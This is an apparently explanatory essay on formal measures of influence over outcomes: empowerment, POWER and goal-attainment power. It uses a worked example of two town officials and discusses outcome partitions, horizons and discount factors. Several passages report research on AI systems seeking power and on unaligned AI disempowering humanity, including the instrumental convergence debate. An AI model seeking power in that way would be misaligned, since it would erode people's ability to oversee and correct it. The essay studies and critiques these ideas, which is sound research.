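# Measuring influence over outcomes: what makes it hard to compute and how it is approximated

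## What an outcome-based measure of influence has to compute

An outcome-based influence measure quantifies how much an agent could change what happens, rather than how much it owns. The agent may be a person, a firm, an AI system or a whole population. Researchers in artificial life, machine learning and AI safety have proposed several such measures since 2005. Each can be written in a line or two of mathematics but is hard to apply to any world much larger than a board game.

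If the aim is for humanity to keep its influence over the future as AI systems grow more capable, someone must be able to tell, at some date, whether it has. This is the practical reason for wanting an outcome-based measure of influence.

The question comes partly from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals are not those of the people it should serve) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that its holder can use for whatever later seems best. Testing the assumption requires measuring both a group's size and the influence it captures. In the comments, Wei Dai distinguished this claim from a stronger one, that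 capturing a similar amount of influence would also lead to an acceptable future. A measure of influence can help test only the weaker claim, because people can keep all their influence and still use it badly.

Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* quantifies part of the idea. It ranks all available actions by how well they serve some goal and measures an action's "optimisation power" in bits. An action in the top eighth has 3 bits, because one must halve the list three times to get down to actions that good. An AI system is compatible with strategy-stealing, in this sense, if it produces the same number of bits for every goal its users might give it. Hubinger worries about a system that serves a chief executive's wish for profit much better than the same person's wish for a world in good shape, so that resources go to the goals that are easy to measure.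 Comparing bits across goals shows how evenly a system serves them, but measuring how much influence its user has requires a different quantity.

### Why not count resources

Money, land and computing power matter because of what their owners can do with them, although they are the obvious things to count because records of them already exist. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives money in a bank account, the sugar around a bacterium and a chimpanzee's rank in its group as examples of goods that are valuable because they open more options. Options need not grow in proportion to resources. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) write the power that a person gets from an amount m of resources as a function f(m), and they consider a linear f plausible where money pays other people to make independent choices in that person's favour.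 Elsewhere f may be nonlinear. For example, if only a very large fortune can pay for some kind of project, a party with twice the wealth has more than twice the power.

Control of resources can also shift without a change in ownership. In the same discussion, Christiano worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. If they hand over the decisions but keep legal title, a register of owners won't show the change.

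Political theorists have argued over the same point. Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding replied that it is not a fallacy if one measures the resources suitably. He may well be right, but finding a suitable measure requires knowing what the resources would let their owner bring about, so measuring resources instead saves little work.

### Two officials, and some vocabulary

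The running example compares how much influence two officials, P and Q, have. P chooses one of four colours for a new bridge, once. Q lays out a road network by making one yes/no decision a year.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the colour of the bridge and the roads that exist. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each combination of actions, and a full set of them, known or learned from data, is a *world model*. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less by giving something t steps away a weight of γ to the power t. The effective horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes still count appreciably, is about 1/(1−γ) steps, or about ten steps when γ = 0.9.

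*Mutual information* takes slightly longer. It is the number of bits that one variable tells, on average, about another. Let X be Q's decision this year and Y the presence or absence of the road a year later. Suppose Q says yes and no equally often and the builders always obey. Anyone who sees the site a year later can then read off the decision, which settles one yes/no question: 1 bit. If the builders do the opposite of what Q decided one time in ten, the site is weaker evidence and the figure drops to 0.53 bits. If they build regardless, it is zero. In general

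I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of decision and result.

If Q always says yes, the mutual information is zero even when the builders obey perfectly, because the decision was never in doubt and observing the site reveals nothing new about it. Mutual information therefore depends on Q's habits as well as Q's position. The standard remedy in information theory is to take the largest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce. This maximum is the *capacity* of the channel from X to Y, and it depends only on p(y|x), which describes how the world responds to X. Klyubin and colleagues point out that taking the maximum also introduces causation, since mutual information is symmetric between X and Y, whereas capacity is calculated by assuming that somebody has complete control over X.

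### Empowerment, potential and effective

Empowerment is this capacity, with a sequence of n actions as X and the situation n steps later as Y:

n-step empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₜ₊ₙ).

Empowerment is measured in bits, and it is zero when nothing the agent does affects the later reading. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can realise more outcomes. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. If their decisions are carried out reliably, after one year P has log₂ 4 = 2 bits and Q has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

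A measure of influence over outcomes can't just count actions, because different actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results. If two of P's four tins contain the same blue, P has four actions but only three outcomes, so P's influence is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

In the original definition, the later reading comes from the agent's own sensor. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as covering both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. Someone assessing a population from outside will more likely use the state of the world instead of a sensor reading. That change is sensible, but the measure then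 includes effects that the people who cause them never notice.

The original formula also requires the agent to choose all its actions in advance. Q would have to make ten years of road decisions today, before seeing the traffic on the first road. Philippe Capdepuy's later version, which Abel and colleagues use as their starting point, lets the agent react to what it observes. It replaces mutual information with "directed information", which counts the influence of earlier actions on later observations but not the influence of observations on actions.

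Capdepuy also separated what an agent could do from what it does, and the question about humanity turns on that difference. Ji, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has many trails to choose from, and so is in control. A hiker who picks one trail among many and walks down it is exerting control. They call the first quantity *potential* empowerment and the second *effective* empowerment. To define them they let the agent draw a label z at the start, which they call a skill. Each skill picks out one way of behaving, reactions included. Then

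effective empowerment of a policy π at s₀ = I^π(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀),

potential empowerment at s₀ = the maximum of the same quantity over all such policies and all distributions of Z.

S₊ is the state at a random future time, chosen by stopping after each step with probability 1−γ. The discount factor γ therefore determines how far into the future the measure extends. Effective empowerment is computed with all skills equally likely, without any maximisation.

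Suppose P always paints every bridge red. P's potential empowerment is still 2 bits, but P's effective empowerment is zero. Potential empowerment seems to be the right measure of whether people have *kept* influence, because low effective empowerment could mean either that a person is content with red or that they have lost access to the other tins. But potential empowerment is calculated as if P makes the best possible use of the position, and real people may not know how to do that. Effective empowerment is also useful for estimating potential empowerment. Since potential empowerment is a maximum over policies, the exact effective empowerment of any policy is a lower bound on it, and a researcher who cannot find the best policy can still try good ones.

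### Average optimal value and POWER

Empowerment counts distinct outcomes, whether or not anyone could want them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards under R that an agent can get starting from s. The average optimal value of s is the average of V*(s) over a distribution of reward functions.

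Turner and colleagues found two defects in the plain average. It rewards the agent for being in s to begin with, over which the agent has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ). So they subtract the starting reward and rescale:

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where E is the expected value over the chosen distribution of reward functions.

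In a small example from their paper, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the second state only on every other step, its POWER is between these values, at about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. POWER therefore depends on whether an agent can keep an outcome as well as whether it can reach it.

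If the other official's choice is fixed and the result of this year's decision lasts, POWER for an official with k options reduces to the expected maximum of k uniform draws, whatever γ is. The chance that all k draws fall below x is x to the power k, so the expected maximum is k/(k+1). This gives 0.80 for P, who has four options, and 0.67 for Q, who has two.

The order is the same as before, but the scale is very different. POWER is 0.50 when there is no choice and never exceeds 1, so the first few options account for most of its range. With 1,024 options, empowerment is 10 bits and POWER is 0.999. The difference in scale also changes each party's share of the total. P holds 67 per cent of the two officials' combined influence by empowerment, and 55 per cent by POWER.

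POWER also depends on which reward functions are included in the average. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution that puts all its weight on rewarding a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER of any state. Whether any average across goals can be neutral is disputed, and this dispute is part of the question of how to choose outcomes.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham's measure lies somewhere between the other two. A goal g is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal, C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains it: 1 if the world is already in g, and otherwise γ times the expected value of C(g) one step later. The person's power is

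goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with ζ > 1,

where the sum runs over all the goals in the chosen set. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose freely among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits, apart from any discount for the wait. That gives P 2 bits and Q 1 bit again, if the goals are the final results of their decisions.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from requirements, which makes it easier to argue with than a formula proposed without a derivation. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it should not affect which situation counts as more powerful, which leads to a sum over goals. Delaying all goals alike should not change the ranking of situations, so the terms of the sum must be powers of C. When someone plays two unconnected games at once, their power in each should add up, which is why the form includes a logarithm.

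The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favors reliability. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a person who chooses between two certain outcomes with a person who chooses between two coin tosses, so that four outcomes are each attainable with probability 1/2. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2 and both people have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the second sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the second person has no power. This may seem harsh, since the second person still chooses between two lotteries, though not between outcomes.

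The larger difference is in the word *attains*. Empowerment and POWER both assume the agent behaves in the best possible way, whereas C(g) is based on a model of how the person would actually behave with that goal in mind, mistakes included. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each leading to a different outcome, and becomes more likely to pick the wrong one as k grows. Heitzig and Potham show that power then peaks at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about 19 options. The person then picks the intended option only 53 per cent of the time, and their power is 2.4 bits. The empowerment of the same position is log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits, and would keep rising with every option added.

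For a perfectly rational person facing a single choice, with the outcomes themselves as goals and ζ = 1, Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is never lower than empowerment. This no longer holds once the person makes mistakes. A gap between the two measures may therefore come from actions that don't reliably produce the intended outcomes or from the person's mistakes in choosing.

Unreliable machinery is easy to add to the example. Let the builders reverse one of Q's decisions in ten, and suppose that Q, knowing this, still chooses as well as possible. The formulas give the following, for one year and without any discount on goals:

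| Measure | P, reliable | Q, reliable | Q, one decision in ten reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |

All three numbers fall, as they should, but empowerment falls by about 47 per cent and POWER by about 5 per cent, or by a fifth if measured from the no-choice level of 0.50. Two reports on the same careless builders could therefore give very different figures for the loss of influence. Any report has to name the measure it uses, and comparisons make sense only within one measure.

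### What someone must supply before the computing starts

The example was straightforward because its description already specified four things. In a real assessment, someone has to decide them, and the formulas don't help with that.

One is the *outcome partition*, which groups detailed states of the world into outcomes that count as different. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reader who can turn a page with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feel of the moving hand counts too. Similarly, P has 2 bits if all four colours count as different, 1 bit if two are dark, two are light and only that difference matters, and 0 bits if the town only wants the bridge painted. For POWER, the distribution of reward functions determines the partition, since states that always earn equal rewards are in effect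 one outcome. For goal-attainment power, the set of goals determines it.

The *horizon*, a number of steps or a discount factor, sets how far ahead outcomes count. P ranks higher over a one-year horizon. But P chooses once and Q chooses every year, so a longer horizon can put Q first even if neither official's powers change.

The table also assumed a *world model*, including the builders' one-in-ten error rate, and *how the others behave*. Suppose Q decides this year whether to build the road that the bridge would carry. P has 2 bits of influence if Q says yes and none if Q says no, because then there is no bridge. P's influence therefore depends partly on Q. Turner and colleagues work with a single agent, so applying POWER to a world with several agents requires including the others' behavior in the transition probabilities. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might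 have. A more cautious assessor could use the guaranteed value, which is what P can secure however Q behaves and is zero in this example.

The measure takes a great deal of computation in large worlds, but these inputs have to be specified first, and any error in them carries directly into the result. Heitzig and Potham, who want AI systems to act on such numbers, warn that faults in training the world model, in its level of detail or in the choice of goals could produce models that are "convenient" but wrong. They worry most about the model of human behaviour. An AI system that overestimated what people can do would compute that they already have plenty of power, and would have no reason to give them more.

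## Choosing which differences between outcomes count

The assessor chooses the outcome partition first, because it defines the outcomes that the world model predicts and the horizon applies to. For the two officials, this choice determines who has any influence.

The table gives each official's empowerment over one year, with obedient builders, under five partitions of the same town. The example also assumes that if Q says yes, Q picks one of 16 kerb designs. Only the partition in the last row distinguishes between these designs.

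| Differences that count | P (bits) | Q (bits) | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours; road or no road | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Dark or light; road or no road | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Road or no road only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Four colours only | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Four colours; no road, or a road with a particular kerb | 2 | 4.09 | 33% |

P drops from 2 bits to 0 if only the road layout counts, and Q drops from 1 bit to 0 if only the colour counts, even though the officials can do the same things in every row.

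### What merging outcomes does

An official's bits never rise when outcomes merge. Information theorists call the general rule the *data-processing inequality*: nothing one does to a reading can add information about what caused it. Let X be the official's choice, Y the detailed state, and Y′ the coarser outcome, which anyone who knows Y can work out. The information that Y carries about X then has two parts, what the coarse outcome already reveals and what the detail adds:

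I(X; Y) = I(X; Y′) + I(X; Y | Y′).

For P's four tins, the 2 bits are 1 bit for dark or light plus 1 bit for which of the two tins of that shade it was. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Y′) is at most I(X; Y). Since this holds for every distribution of choices, it also holds for the maximum over distributions, which is empowerment. Similarly, someone who sees only the last state of a sequence can learn no more about the actions behind it than someone who also sees the intermediate states (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

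A figure from a coarse partition is therefore a lower bound on the figure from any finer version of it, so it is useful even to an assessor who can model only the broad outlines of a situation. The influence share has no such bound, because merging outcomes can raise or lower it. Merging the colours into dark and light takes P's share from 67 to 50 per cent, and ignoring the roads takes it to 100. Some rankings are the same under every partition, but here an assessor could put either official ahead by choosing the partition, without recording anything false.

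### Why a finer partition is not a safer one

A cautious assessor might keep every difference to avoid losing one that matters. The last row of the table shows the drawback of this approach, as Q overtakes P because of kerbs.

The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose Q can end the road anywhere along 100 metres of riverbank. If surveyors record the position to the nearest metre, Q has about 100 outcomes, or 6.6 bits. Recording it to the nearest centimetre gives 13.3 bits, and to the nearest millimetre 16.6. Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits, which is more than P gets from the whole choice of colour, and the total has no upper limit because the position can always be specified more finely.

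Belikov works through the general case, in which the outcome is the action plus random noise, and the action and noise are both normally distributed. As the noise shrinks towards zero, an observer can recover the action ever more precisely, and the mutual information grows without limit. It does the same if the actions can be arbitrarily large. A finite answer therefore requires a limit on the size of actions and some noise in the actions or observations. The capacity is then ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²), where σ is the largest standard deviation allowed for the actions and N is the standard deviation of the noise.

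Real builders' work already contains some noise, though rarely enough to hide every difference that nobody cares about. If the assessor adds more, someone has to choose the amount. A centimetre of noise has much the same effect as ignoring differences below a centimetre, so choosing the amount of noise is in effect choosing an outcome partition.

A finer resolution can also hide large differences between parties. Suppose one person can place a barrier anywhere along a kilometre and another can shift it by at most a metre. At a resolution of one centimetre, the first has 16.6 bits and the second has 6.6, so the first holds 71 per cent of the total. At one micrometre, they have 29.9 and 19.9 bits, and the first holds 60 per cent. Each refinement adds the same number of bits to both, so their shares approach 50 per cent each, although the first person still has a thousand times as much room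 as the second.

### Bits that serve no purpose

The extra bits may be of no use to anyone. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al., October 2026) proves this with a world in which an agent chooses among K actions, each leading immediately to its own permanent state, and all K states lie within a distance ε of one point. With discount factor γ, the agent's empowerment is γ log K, which has no upper limit as K grows. But for any reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the choice of action changes the agent's average reward by at most 2γε. As K grows and ε shrinks, a state can therefore have arbitrarily high empowerment while giving the agent arbitrarily little ability to increase such a reward.

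If Q could choose among a million positions for the end of the road in the town, all within half a metre of the same spot, Q would have about 20 bits before discounting, compared with P's 2. Yet Q's choice would change no driver's journey by more than about a metre.

Ji and colleagues also show that high empowerment guarantees some usefulness in one setting. The world has a finite number of states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance that they set by a rule. The agent learns the rewards and then uses whichever of its skills suits them best. Averaged over many draws, its reward is at least about half the mutual information between skill and outcome, measured in nats (a bit is 0.69 nats).

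But this is only a lower bound, and it doesn't rank positions. In one example from Ji and colleagues, an agent has two destinations and always reaches the one it wants. Another agent has three and reaches the intended one 77 per cent of the time, with its misses divided evenly between the other two. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0.57, yet the second earns more on average when rewards are random, 0.95 against 0.80. That order depends on their choice to give rewards a larger variance when there are more destinations. With the same variance for both agents, the first earns more, 0.56 against 0.55.

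The guarantee no longer holds when people's wishes differ mainly over things the agent can't affect. Ji and colleagues construct cases where empowerment is arbitrarily high but the agent is of no use. P is such a case if the townspeople disagree about roads and are indifferent to colours, because its 2 bits of empowerment don't help anyone.

### One robot, two partitions

The choice of partition also changes how an empowerment-seeking agent behaves. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ant-like robot in a closed arena with a ball. Their algorithm rewards the robot for reaching states from which it has many distinguishable skills.

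In one version, the outcome included all 42 variables describing the scene, among them the robot's joint angles, its position and the position of the ball. The robot walked to the centre of the arena and stayed there, and its skills took it from there in all directions. In the other version, only the two coordinates of the ball counted. The robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. The robot could use everything it observed to steer itself in both versions, which differed only in the variables over which empowerment was defined.

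Both behaviours make sense. A robot in the middle of the arena has the most places to go. The 42 variables include the ball, but the robot could presumably get most of its bits more easily by moving its own body. Measuring human influence by counting every difference between outcomes would cause the same problem. A prisoner in a cell can adopt about as many postures as a head of government, so if the partition included joint angles, the two would have nearly equal measured influence.

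Useless bits also appeared in practice in the 42-variable version. The team tried a variant of its method that conditions on the robot's starting state, as the definition of empowerment requires, but it found high mutual information in small perturbations, without any meaningful behaviour. The researchers knew that trivial behaviour can score well, so they also judged their agents by outside measures, such as the robot's distance from the centre or from the ball.

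### Rewards for every state

POWER and goal-attainment power measure what an agent can do towards some goal, so whether they ignore trivial differences, such as a few millimetres in an object's position, depends on which goals someone chooses. Treating all states alike looks like the most neutral choice, but it makes those trivial differences count.

With independent, uniform rewards and no kerbs in the model, POWER was 0.67 for Q and 0.80 for P. If the modeller treats the 16 kerb designs as separate states, Q has 17 options and a POWER of 0.94. Splitting an outcome into more states gives it more reward draws, and so more chances of a high reward.

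If chance determines the kerb design instead, the same split lowers Q's POWER from 0.67 to 0.63. The reward Q can expect from a road is now the average of 16 draws, which is nearly always close to 0.5, so Q has less to gain from choosing. A modeller can therefore raise or lower Q's POWER by adding detail, depending on whether Q controls that detail.

Ji and colleagues offer a remedy for detail that the agent doesn't control. When a state splits into two equally likely halves, they double the variance of the reward for each half. The average over the pair then has the same variance as the original state's reward, so the split makes no difference. This requires a reference weight for every state, and each half must get half the original's weight. If the modeller splits only some of the states and then gives every state equal weight again, the distortion returns. So someone still has to decide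 which differences count, for example by deciding that 16 kinds of road together weigh as much as one empty plot.

### The dispute over the distribution of goals

This matters beyond measurement because Turner and colleagues introduced POWER to support a claim about AI, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as gaining power, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. An obvious objection to any theorem supporting this thesis is that the result may come from the choice of goal distribution. For example, if one picks each state's reward at random, regions with many states will usually contain the best state.

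Turner and colleagues reply with an argument from symmetry. It starts with any distribution of reward functions and considers every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose that position A offers a copy of every option that position B offers, meaning that swapping some of the state labels turns B's options into a subset of A's. The same swap then turns each shuffle that gives B more POWER into a different shuffle that gives A more. So at least half of the shuffles that give the two positions unequal POWER favour A. The argument does not assume that rewards are independent or uniform, and it applies even if one starts from a single known reward function.

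I find this a good answer to the charge of having picked a convenient distribution, though it leaves two gaps.

First, a majority gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. Designers, after all, usually try to specify a good reward function, though Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

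The second gap is the partition, which is how outcomes are divided into states. Suppose an agent cares only about its final state. One action leads to a single final state, and another lets the agent choose between two others. The second action can reach the best of the three in two thirds of the shuffles. If the single state is instead described as three states that differ in a trivial detail the agent can choose, the first action leads to three of the five final states and can reach the best one in 60 per cent of the shuffles. The result depends on how many states the description contains because shuffling treats states as interchangeable.

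Philosophers have also doubted the wider claim. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence establishes instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. An assessor faces the same difficulty when neither of two positions contains a copy of the other's options. The symmetry argument doesn't rank such positions, so any ranking has to come from the chosen distribution.

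### Goals as sets of states

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which there is a road, regardless of its kerbs. In the 2025 version of their work, they reject single states as goals because they consider them too specific for complex worlds with many agents. They also note that such goals behave badly when someone refines the world model.

Their formula shows why. Suppose Q decides for certain whether there will be a road. If the goals are "road" and "no road", Q has 1 bit of goal-attainment power. Now suppose a more detailed model gives the road one of eight kerbs at random, and the empty plot one of eight patterns of weeds. If each of the 16 detailed states is a goal, Q can attain each with a probability of at most 1/8. The sum of the squared probabilities is 16 × 1/64 = ¼, which gives −2 bits. Q's empowerment is still 1 bit, since the kerbs and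 weeds add no information about the decision. Q's goal-attainment power also stays at 1 bit if the goals are sets of states.

The example also shows that the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure. Merging the detailed states back into "road" and "no road" raises Q's power from −2 bits to 1 bit.

An assessor who uses sets of states as goals needs a rule for which sets to include. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham require only *coverage*, which means that every state must belong to at least one goal. This keeps anyone's power from falling below zero, because the present state always fulfils some goal. But coverage does little to stop an assessor from padding the list. Suppose ten goals on the list require a road (a shorter drive to the hospital, a route for lorries and so on) and one requires an empty plot. Q then has log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and overtakes P, whose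 four colours appear once each.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the danger in an appendix. Some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, which leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. As an alternative, they propose making every state a goal, which ties the goals to the world model and makes the measure easier to compute. But this restores the sensitivity to refinement that they had wanted to avoid, so someone could manipulate the measure by splitting states, just as they could by padding a list of goals.

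### Where a partition can come from

The simplest approach is to pick a list of variables by hand. For a task with a robotic gripper and three cubes, *Scaling Empowered Agents* counts only the nine coordinates of the cubes. For Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, it counts only the agent's inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent that wanted control over their exact values would value the ability to damage its own health. That reason is sensible, but it is also a judgment about what is good for the agent. Counting only the inventory may have affected the results, since an agent that seeks control over its inventory has a direct reason to collect materials and make tools. The agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. A hand-picked list reflects somebody's view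 of what the agent is there to do, but at least everyone can read the list and object to it.

Another option is to count only the differences the agent can perceive, as in the original definition of empowerment. Human senses have limited resolution, which keeps measured influence finite, and by the data-processing inequality it can't exceed the value based on the full state of the world. But the measure then depends on people's instruments and sources of information. A better microscope would increase its owner's measured influence, and an AI system that filtered what people see could change their measured influence without changing what they can do. Trivial differences can also still count. Belikov points out that an agent seeking empowerment may fixate on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds at once.

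Counting only differences that people care about would exclude the switch, but the assessor would then depend on people's present wishes and on some rule about whose wishes count. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals, arguing that goals change and that observers can't reliably identify them. They instead count any condition that a person might desire. They also mention a middle way, in which an AI system would weight possible goals by its changing beliefs about which ones people really have. This would give trivial goals little weight, but it could hide losses of influence. If people had stopped wanting something, losing the ability to get it would barely reduce their measured influence.

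Finally, an assessor can leave the grouping to a trained model. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive sets of goals from the internal representations of large language models, without needing data about particular individuals. In the soccer experiment, two skills counted as different only if a learned representation separated them in a simple, linear way. When the researchers allowed a more flexible comparison, it fitted the collected data too closely, which made training less stable and the behaviour worse.

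With a learned partition, the distinctions come from the training data and from what the model's developers trained it to do. They aren't explicitly listed, and some will be spurious, as when two wordings of the same sentence count as two outcomes. Retraining the model also changes the partition, so an assessor comparing human influence in two different years has to use the same model for both, even if a newer one describes the world better.

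## Choosing the time horizon

After choosing a partition, an assessor still has to decide how far ahead to look, and this decision determines which of the two officials ranks higher. Suppose the assessor uses the original partition, which distinguishes all four colours and every road, and assumes that the builders obey and that paint and roads last. After n years, Q has made n yes/no decisions and could have produced any of 2ⁿ layouts, which is n bits, while P stays at 2 bits.

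| Horizon | P (bits) | Q (bits) | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 10 years | 2 | 10 | 17% |

Q has more influence than P over longer horizons because roads accumulate, so the layout in year ten still depends on the decision from year one. Repainting the bridge every year wouldn't increase P's influence, since only the last coat is visible at the end. If floods washed away each road before the next one was built, Q would have 1 bit at every horizon. Lengthening the horizon therefore favours parties whose effects accumulate over those that have many options now. Over a whole lifetime, a newborn may have more possible futures than a prime minister, even though the prime minister has more influence today.

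### A cut-off or a discount

The table uses a fixed number of steps, whereas Ji and colleagues stop after each step with probability 1−γ. Suppose the town's records are dated. P's colour shows unless the process stops before the first year ends, so P has 2γ bits. Q has one bit for each year that has passed, or γ/(1−γ) bits on average. At γ = 0.5 both have 1 bit. At γ = 0.9 P has 1.8 bits and Q has 9, so P's share is 17 per cent, the same as with a ten-year cut-off. In this example the two methods give the same shares for every γ if the cut-off is 1/(1−γ) years.

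A cut-off and a discount give different results when effects arrive late. If the bridge takes ten years to build, P has no influence under a nine-year cut-off and 2 bits under a ten-year one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, P has 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7 bits. The discount avoids the sudden jump, but it spreads the weight more widely than the phrase "a horizon of ten years" suggests. About 35 per cent of the weight falls at ten years or later, and 12 per cent at twenty years or later.

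The time horizon that a discount factor γ sets also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is ten months if steps are monthly and ten years if they are yearly. An assessor who switches from yearly to monthly steps has to raise γ to about 0.991 to keep the ten-year horizon.

### Deciding in advance or along the way

The original formula has the agent choose all its actions in advance. This makes no difference over one step, because the agent has nothing to react to yet, or in a world without chance, because an agent with a good model could have predicted everything it would see.

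When a process involves chance and several steps, having to commit to a choice in advance can remove all of Q's influence. Suppose that the town will draw lots next year to decide which of two firms works on the north bank and which on the south. Q will pick a firm to build the road the year after, and only the bank on which the road ends up counts. If Q has to name a firm today, the road is equally likely to end up on either bank, whichever firm Q names, so Q has 0 bits of influence. If Q can wait for the draw, Q can choose the bank and so has 1 bit.

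A fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores whatever happens along the way, so the figure for fixed sequences is a lower bound on the figure for policies that react. Salge and colleagues mostly use fixed sequences because each can then count as a single action, which greatly simplifies the calculation. In 2013 they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be right for the mazes and balancing tasks they discuss, but it seems unlikely for people over decades, because people adjust their plans all the time. An assessor who applies the original formula over a long horizon will probably understate what they can do.

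### When every position looks the same

Lengthening the horizon can also erase differences between parties. For example, if an agent on a 5×5 grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and nothing is random, its empowerment depends only on how many cells it can reach within the horizon.

| Steps | Centre: cells in reach | Centre (bits) | Corner: cells in reach | Corner (bits) |
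|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 25 | 4.64 | 22 | 4.46 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

The centre's lead is largest at two steps and disappears at eight, the distance between opposite corners. From then on, every cell has log₂ 25 bits.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, mapped empowerment on another grid at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. At 32 steps, it was almost the same in every cell. They then trained agents to seek out high-empowerment cells before teaching them to reach particular goals. This pre-training sped up the later learning, but it helped less with a short horizon, and a horizon that was too long also hurt. They concluded that the best number of steps depends on the environment.

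A flat map can still be useful. If the 5×5 grid also has a pit that an agent can fall into but never leave, an agent in the pit has 0 bits at every horizon, while an agent anywhere else has log₂ 26, or 4.70, bits once the horizon is long enough. A long horizon therefore still separates agents that have lost influence permanently from those that need a little time to regain it. That is roughly the right distinction for judging whether humanity has permanently lost influence. But it ignores how long recovery takes, and a person may not have time for eight steps.

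### How the discount factor changes POWER

POWER has no cut-off, so γ alone sets its time horizon. Experiments on grid mazes show how γ affects the ranking of positions. Each cell's reward was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

At γ = 0.01, almost nothing beyond the next step counts. Junctions had the most POWER, corridors less and dead ends the least, and all the junctions had about the same POWER. This pattern follows from the formula k/(k+1), which gives the approximate POWER of a position with k options. Counting staying put, a dead end offers two cells for the next step, a corridor three and a three-way junction four, so their POWER is about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

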